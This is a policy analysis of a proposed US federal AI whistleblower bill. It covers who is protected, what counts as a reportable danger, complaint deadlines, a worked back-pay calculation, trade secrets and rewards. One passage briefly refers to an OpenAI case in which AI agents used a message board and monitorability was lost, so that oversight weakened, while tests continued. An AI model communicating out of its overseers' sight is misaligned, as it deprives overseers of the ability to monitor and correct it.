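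That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also put whistleblower provisions in their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released on 4 June. The draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

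In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Any single lawmaker can block this fast procedure, as CBS News explains in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, but did not name an objector or explain the failure.

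Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had blocked a different AI bill earlier that month, but this does not mean he was the senator who objected to Grassley's bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill Paul blocked would have required developers to build an emergency off switch into advanced models. He feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. Grassley's bill does not regulate how AI is built, but its definition of AI is broad enough to raise a similar worry.

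*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, with much of their attention on chip exports to China. The fate of the whistleblower amendment therefore appeared undecided. If it fails, Grassley's bill will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats will hold both chambers and most of the bill's sponsors are Democrats.

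### Who could report, and what

The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work, not only frontier model developers. Its coverage is much wider than that of California's SB 53, which leaves out contractors. Sayidali and her co-authors say the defence amendment added contractors, but Grassley's original text already includes them.

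The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, which still leaves a gap. METR pays the evaluators who have desks at Anthropic. On a plain reading, one of them could bring a claim against METR but not against Anthropic, even if Anthropic punished them for making a report. People who work for an AI company through a staffing agency might have the same problem, and unpaid advisers would have no employer to bring a claim against.

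Workers could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire an advanced AI system "by theft or other means". The system must perform at or above the level that experts generally consider state of the art at the time. An engineer could report an unsecured server even if nobody had stolen the system.

The bill defines an "AI violation" as any breach of federal law that relates to AI or happens during its development, deployment or use. The term also covers a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The definition does not include breaches of state law. An employee who reported that a company had ignored its safety framework, which California's SB 53 forbids, would therefore have to rely on state law for protection unless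 the lapse also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

The danger standard does not require a minimum number of deaths. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. These harms would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but he thinks they are clearly a substantial and specific danger to public health.

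A general fear about superintelligence would probably not be specific enough to meet the standard. The employee must also report that the company failed to respond properly, not just that a danger exists. In OpenAI's case, someone who wrote to an official in late May about the agents' message board might have struggled to show this, because the company had barely had time to respond. The argument would have been much stronger after 27 June, when staff received an alert and let the tests continue. In either case, the employee would need only a reasonable belief.

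The bill also excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. A company might argue that this exclusion covers an AI assistant in its office software. The drafters presumably wanted to leave out spelling checkers, but the wording is outdated now that office software contains some of the most capable models.

### Whom they could tell

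The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or any congressional committee. It doesn't limit the agencies to federal ones, so a state attorney general's office would probably count. It would also protect workers who tell a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Workers who testify or help with an official investigation would have protection too.

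The bill does not list journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. It would therefore have done little to protect Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for talking to METR and other safety groups before OpenAI dismissed them. It would have helped more with their warnings to managers, because they would not have needed to link the loss of monitorability to 50 deaths, though they would still have had to describe a specific danger.

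### Complaints, deadlines and contracts

The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone because of a protected report. The ban extends to conditions "of employment or post-employment", which matters at companies that control when former staff can sell their shares. A former employee excluded from a share sale for writing to a regulator would have a good argument that the company had retaliated.

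A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. Grassley's text borrows this procedure from a federal aviation law, which gives people 90 days to file (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court, where either side could ask for a jury.

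The right to move a complaint from the Labor Department to court addresses a known weakness of the aviation whistleblower system. Wilson and her colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. The department's safety agency took nearly four years to investigate his complaint, and another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. He died before the questioning was finished. His case shows how long a worker may have to wait without the right to go to court, though one case can't establish how long the agency usually takes.

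The bill's time limits for going to court are confusing. It would bar suits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. If both of the shorter limits applied, the ten-year limit would never matter, so the drafters may have meant the later of the two. Legal 500 calls this a six-year period for making a claim. That could badly mislead someone who has just lost a job, because employees must complain to the Labor Department before they can sue, and they have only 90 days to file that complaint.

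Workers could not waive these rights under the bill, and an employer could not use a contract, company policy or arbitration clause to stop them from bringing a claim. SB 53, by contrast, permits arbitration agreements. A jury trial would also make it harder for a company to keep its reasons for a dismissal private.

### A worked claim

Suppose the bill is law and an engineer testing models at an AI company finds that a new model, with a little manipulation, gives very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in an attack. The Institute for Law & AI used this example to criticise a draft of California's SB 53. The final version of SB 53 has the same gap, because the weapons it lists do not include ordinary bombs.

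The company has not lied about the test, and releasing the model breaks no law. The engineer warns her manager, who goes ahead with the release. She then sends a summary of the results to the Department of Commerce, and the company dismisses her on 1 February.

She files her complaint with the Department of Labor on 1 March, before the 2 May deadline. She has to show that she reasonably believed the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger, and that her report contributed to her dismissal. Under the aviation law's rules, the company can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

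The department has not decided by 28 August, 180 days after she filed, so she goes to court. She wins on 1 August of the following year, exactly 18 months after losing her job. For the first six of those months she had no work, and for the other 12 she earned $10,000 a month elsewhere. The bill awards twice the back pay that the company would otherwise owe her:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
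| Months without work | 6 × $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Months in the lower-paid job | 12 × ($20,000 − $10,000) | $120,000 |
| Back pay otherwise owed | $120,000 + $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Back pay under the bill | 2 × $240,000 | $480,000 |

This assumes that the court subtracts what she earned in the new job, as courts usually do. The bill also adds interest but sets no rate. At 5 per cent simple interest from each missed payday, she would get about $10,500 more, for a total of roughly $490,000. If the court applied interest to the doubled amount, she would get about $21,000 more, for a total of roughly $500,000.

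She could also get her old job back, with the seniority she would have reached. The company would have to compensate her for other losses and pay her reasonable legal costs, including the fees of any expert who explained the explosives test to the jury.

Shares could matter more than salary. If $300,000 of her shares would have vested during those 18 months, and the court counted them as back pay, doubling them would add $600,000 to the award. The bill does not define back pay, so the two sides would probably fight hardest over whether it includes shares. A company that pays its staff mostly in shares would have a strong reason to argue that it does not.

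Small changes to the facts could have left her without a claim under the bill. If she had waited until June to file, she would have missed the first deadline and therefore could not have gone to court. The bill also would not have protected her if the company had dismissed her for sending the same summary to a newspaper instead of the Department of Commerce.

### Dangers that break no law

Supporters and critics disagree most about whether to protect reports of lawful conduct. Supporters argue that new dangers often appear before any law forbids them, and that other legal routes offer little help. Forty-four states have a common-law rule against dismissals that violate public policy, but Wilson and her colleagues say courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. Complaints to the SEC have a similar weakness. An employee can argue that a company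 misled investors about its safety promises, but this argument isn't available if the company made no such promises, even if it was reckless.

The standard also has precedent. Sayidali et al. point out that federal employees have been able to report "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Railroad workers can also report hazardous conditions that break no rule.

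The best argument against it is that an employer can't tell in advance what the law requires. A company can check whether it broke a rule, but two competent researchers may look at the same test and disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. A jury would then have to decide whether the company had responded "appropriately", or at least whether the employee had good reason to think it had not. Much of AI safety has no settled standards, unlike railroads, which have engineering standards for cracked rails.

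Mistaken reports are a real drawback, but a tolerable one, because under the bill they mostly waste an official's time. The company does not have to agree with the employee, delay a release or fix anything. It only has to avoid punishing the employee for telling an official or a manager.

### Reporters and the public

One argument for protecting disclosure to the press is that officials may do nothing, particularly when no law gives them power over the danger. One AI employee in an anonymous survey thought that talking to journalists "might be the most effective approach" for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a proper channel.

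Publicity can also bring scattered witnesses together. After the death of a second Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees made their concerns public. Wilson and her colleagues argue that each had seen a separate hazard without knowing about the others, so the company could dismiss their complaints one at a time.

The argument for protecting only disclosures to officials is that they can check a claim before anyone acts on it, which matters because publication can't be undone. This limit also made the bill easier to support for legislators who worry about trade secrets.

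The best compromise would be a staged rule like the European Union's, which protects some public disclosures after official routes have failed. Grassley's bill has no such stage, but it partly serves the same purpose by protecting employees who report to any member of Congress. A senator who finds a report convincing can raise it in a public hearing, though the employee then depends on a politician to decide what the public should know.

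### Trade secrets and security flaws

Some reports have to include sensitive facts. An engineer who reports that thieves could copy a model has to explain how, and that explanation would help the thieves. Companies therefore have good reason to want reports to go to as few people as possible, through a secure system.

Wilson and her colleagues reply that the fear may be overblown, since they found few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. They argue that the finding that a model is dangerous need not be a secret, even if the company's training method is. If proving the danger requires revealing a secret, the employee can give it to an official in confidence, and a court can seal the documents.

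Their reply is stronger for crimes than for dangers that break no law. The existing federal immunity for trade secrets applies only when someone reports or investigates a suspected violation of law. Grassley's bill counts a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" but doesn't forbid that failure. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure. A company could therefore argue that the engineer in the example broke trade secret law by sending confidential test results to the Department of Commerce, and so lost the bill's protection.

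A court might reject that argument, because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. But an employee would have to risk reporting before knowing how a court would rule. Congress could easily remove the doubt by extending the immunity to anyone who reports a danger in confidence to an official the bill allows them to tell. Companies would lose little, since publishing the secret would still be illegal.

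### Rewards

The bill would not pay whistleblowers for information. Its remedies aim to restore what a whistleblower lost, and double back pay would be available only after retaliation. Chuck Grassley has supported rewards elsewhere. In 1986 he strengthened the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from his office, reports about $85 billion in recoveries since then.

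The SEC's whistleblower programme paid more than $2.2 billion in rewards to 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. That averages almost $5 million each, although a few very large awards may have raised the average. Rewards of that size could persuade someone to risk a career in an industry where shares earned over a few years may be worth millions.

Rewards might also tempt people to report weak cases, or to go to the government before giving their company a chance to fix the problem. The second worry looks exaggerated, since most people who won SEC awards had first reported the problem internally.

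A more practical obstacle is that a danger that breaks no law produces no fine or recovery from which to pay a reward. The SEC pays when information leads to successful enforcement, and the False Claims Act pays when the government recovers money, so neither programme's total is evidence of how well rewards would work for safety warnings. Congress could pay a fixed sum for a warning that an agency later confirmed, but the agency would have to decide how much a prevented disaster was worth. Leaving rewards out seems reasonable for a first law, especially as AI employees who uncover securities fraud can already use the SEC's programme.

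### Which agency should receive reports

The bill sends retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor but does not choose an agency to receive employees' warnings. The Institute for Law & AI thinks any federal law on AI whistleblowing should set up a hotline or a designated office, so that employees know where to go and officials can learn to handle sensitive technical evidence. Federal laws on railroads and road transport already require an agency to create a process for reporting security problems. In 2025 the institute suggested giving this role to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had been responsible for collecting information from frontier developers.

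A single office might also fail employees, because its leaders might be close to the industry or hostile to a particular company, and its staff might lack the expertise. Letting employees choose between agencies, Congress and law enforcement gives them alternatives. The institute notes that companies would feel safer if the designated channel were the only protected one, but employees would then lose that choice.

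Congress could combine the two approaches by creating a specialist office as the normal route for disclosures while still protecting people who go elsewhere. In aviation, the Labor Department handles retaliation complaints and the Federal Aviation Administration investigates safety. Under the same division for AI, labour officials would not have to judge how dangerous a model is, but they would still need expert help to decide whether an employee's fear was reasonable.

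### What supporters would add

Sayidali and her co-authors, who include the founder of AIWI, call the bill the strongest proposal so far but say it does not yet deal with every pressure that keeps insiders quiet. Wilson and her colleagues, who also support it, list seven features of an ideal law. The bill includes some of them fully and others only in part.

| What Wilson and colleagues want | What Grassley's bill contains |
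|---|---|
| A ban on company policies that stop staff from telling the government about illegality, serious risks or broken public commitments | Such contracts and policies cannot remove the bill's rights, but companies may still write them; broken commitments alone do not count |
| No retaliation for internal reports or reports to government | Yes |
| Cover for contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns | Paid employees and independent contractors |
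| No enforcement of arbitration clauses or non-disclosure agreements against protected reports | Yes |
| Permission to share trade secrets with oversight bodies, but not the public | No specific provision |
| A route to federal court after 180 days | Yes |
| A duty to tell employees about their rights | No |

The missing duty to inform employees may be the easiest omission to fix. One survey respondent had "no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believed that using them would breach a confidentiality agreement. That belief might well have been wrong, but it would still stop someone from reporting. It would also make sense to ban confidentiality clauses that prohibit such reporting, not just make them unenforceable.

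Wilson and her colleagues also praise aviation workers' right to refuse work that they reasonably believe violates safety rules. Under Grassley's bill, an AI engineer whose manager told her to switch off a safeguard could report the order but would have no separate right to refuse it. Such a right would be harder to apply to AI because there are fewer safety rules that an order could violate.

### The case for leaving the law alone

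Few people have argued publicly against the bill. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold found no substantial resistance from the industry. They noted that even commentators who usually oppose regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, had reacted well to similar protections in a draft of SB 53. The failure in September shows that at least one senator opposed the bill or wanted changes, but the objection is unknown because no reason was stated.

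The strongest objection to the bill is that its definitions are too broad. It counts machine learning, and any system that can learn from data, as artificial intelligence, and it covers any employer that uses it. It also protects reports of any federal offence "committed during" the use of AI, which could include an ordinary tax or pay offence at a bank that uses a fraud-detection model. A company with no connection to frontier AI could therefore face a new kind of lawsuit because a former employee's complaint mentioned such software.

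The bill's breadth is partly deliberate, since a faulty hospital AI system can hurt people even if it isn't a frontier model. Congress could limit the federal offences covered to those that AI helped to cause, while keeping the danger standard for every employer. This would exclude the oddest claims without affecting the engineers whom supporters mainly want to protect.

Others could reasonably call the bill unnecessary. Most people who build frontier models work in California, where SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law already apply. New York and Illinois also protect some reports of danger.

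But companies can move or hire elsewhere, and even in California the engineer in the worked example might have no claim under either of the state's main statutes. The bill has no clause displacing state law, so it would apparently set a federal minimum and leave stronger state protections in place.

Bullock and Arnold consider it an advantage that the bill requires nothing of companies except that they not retaliate. For someone who wants dangerous projects stopped, this is also its main weakness. If the Department of Commerce read the engineer's summary and agreed with her, nothing in the bill would let the department delay the model, order better safeguards or even demand the full test results. It would need powers from another law, such as the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November and might advance without Obernolte.
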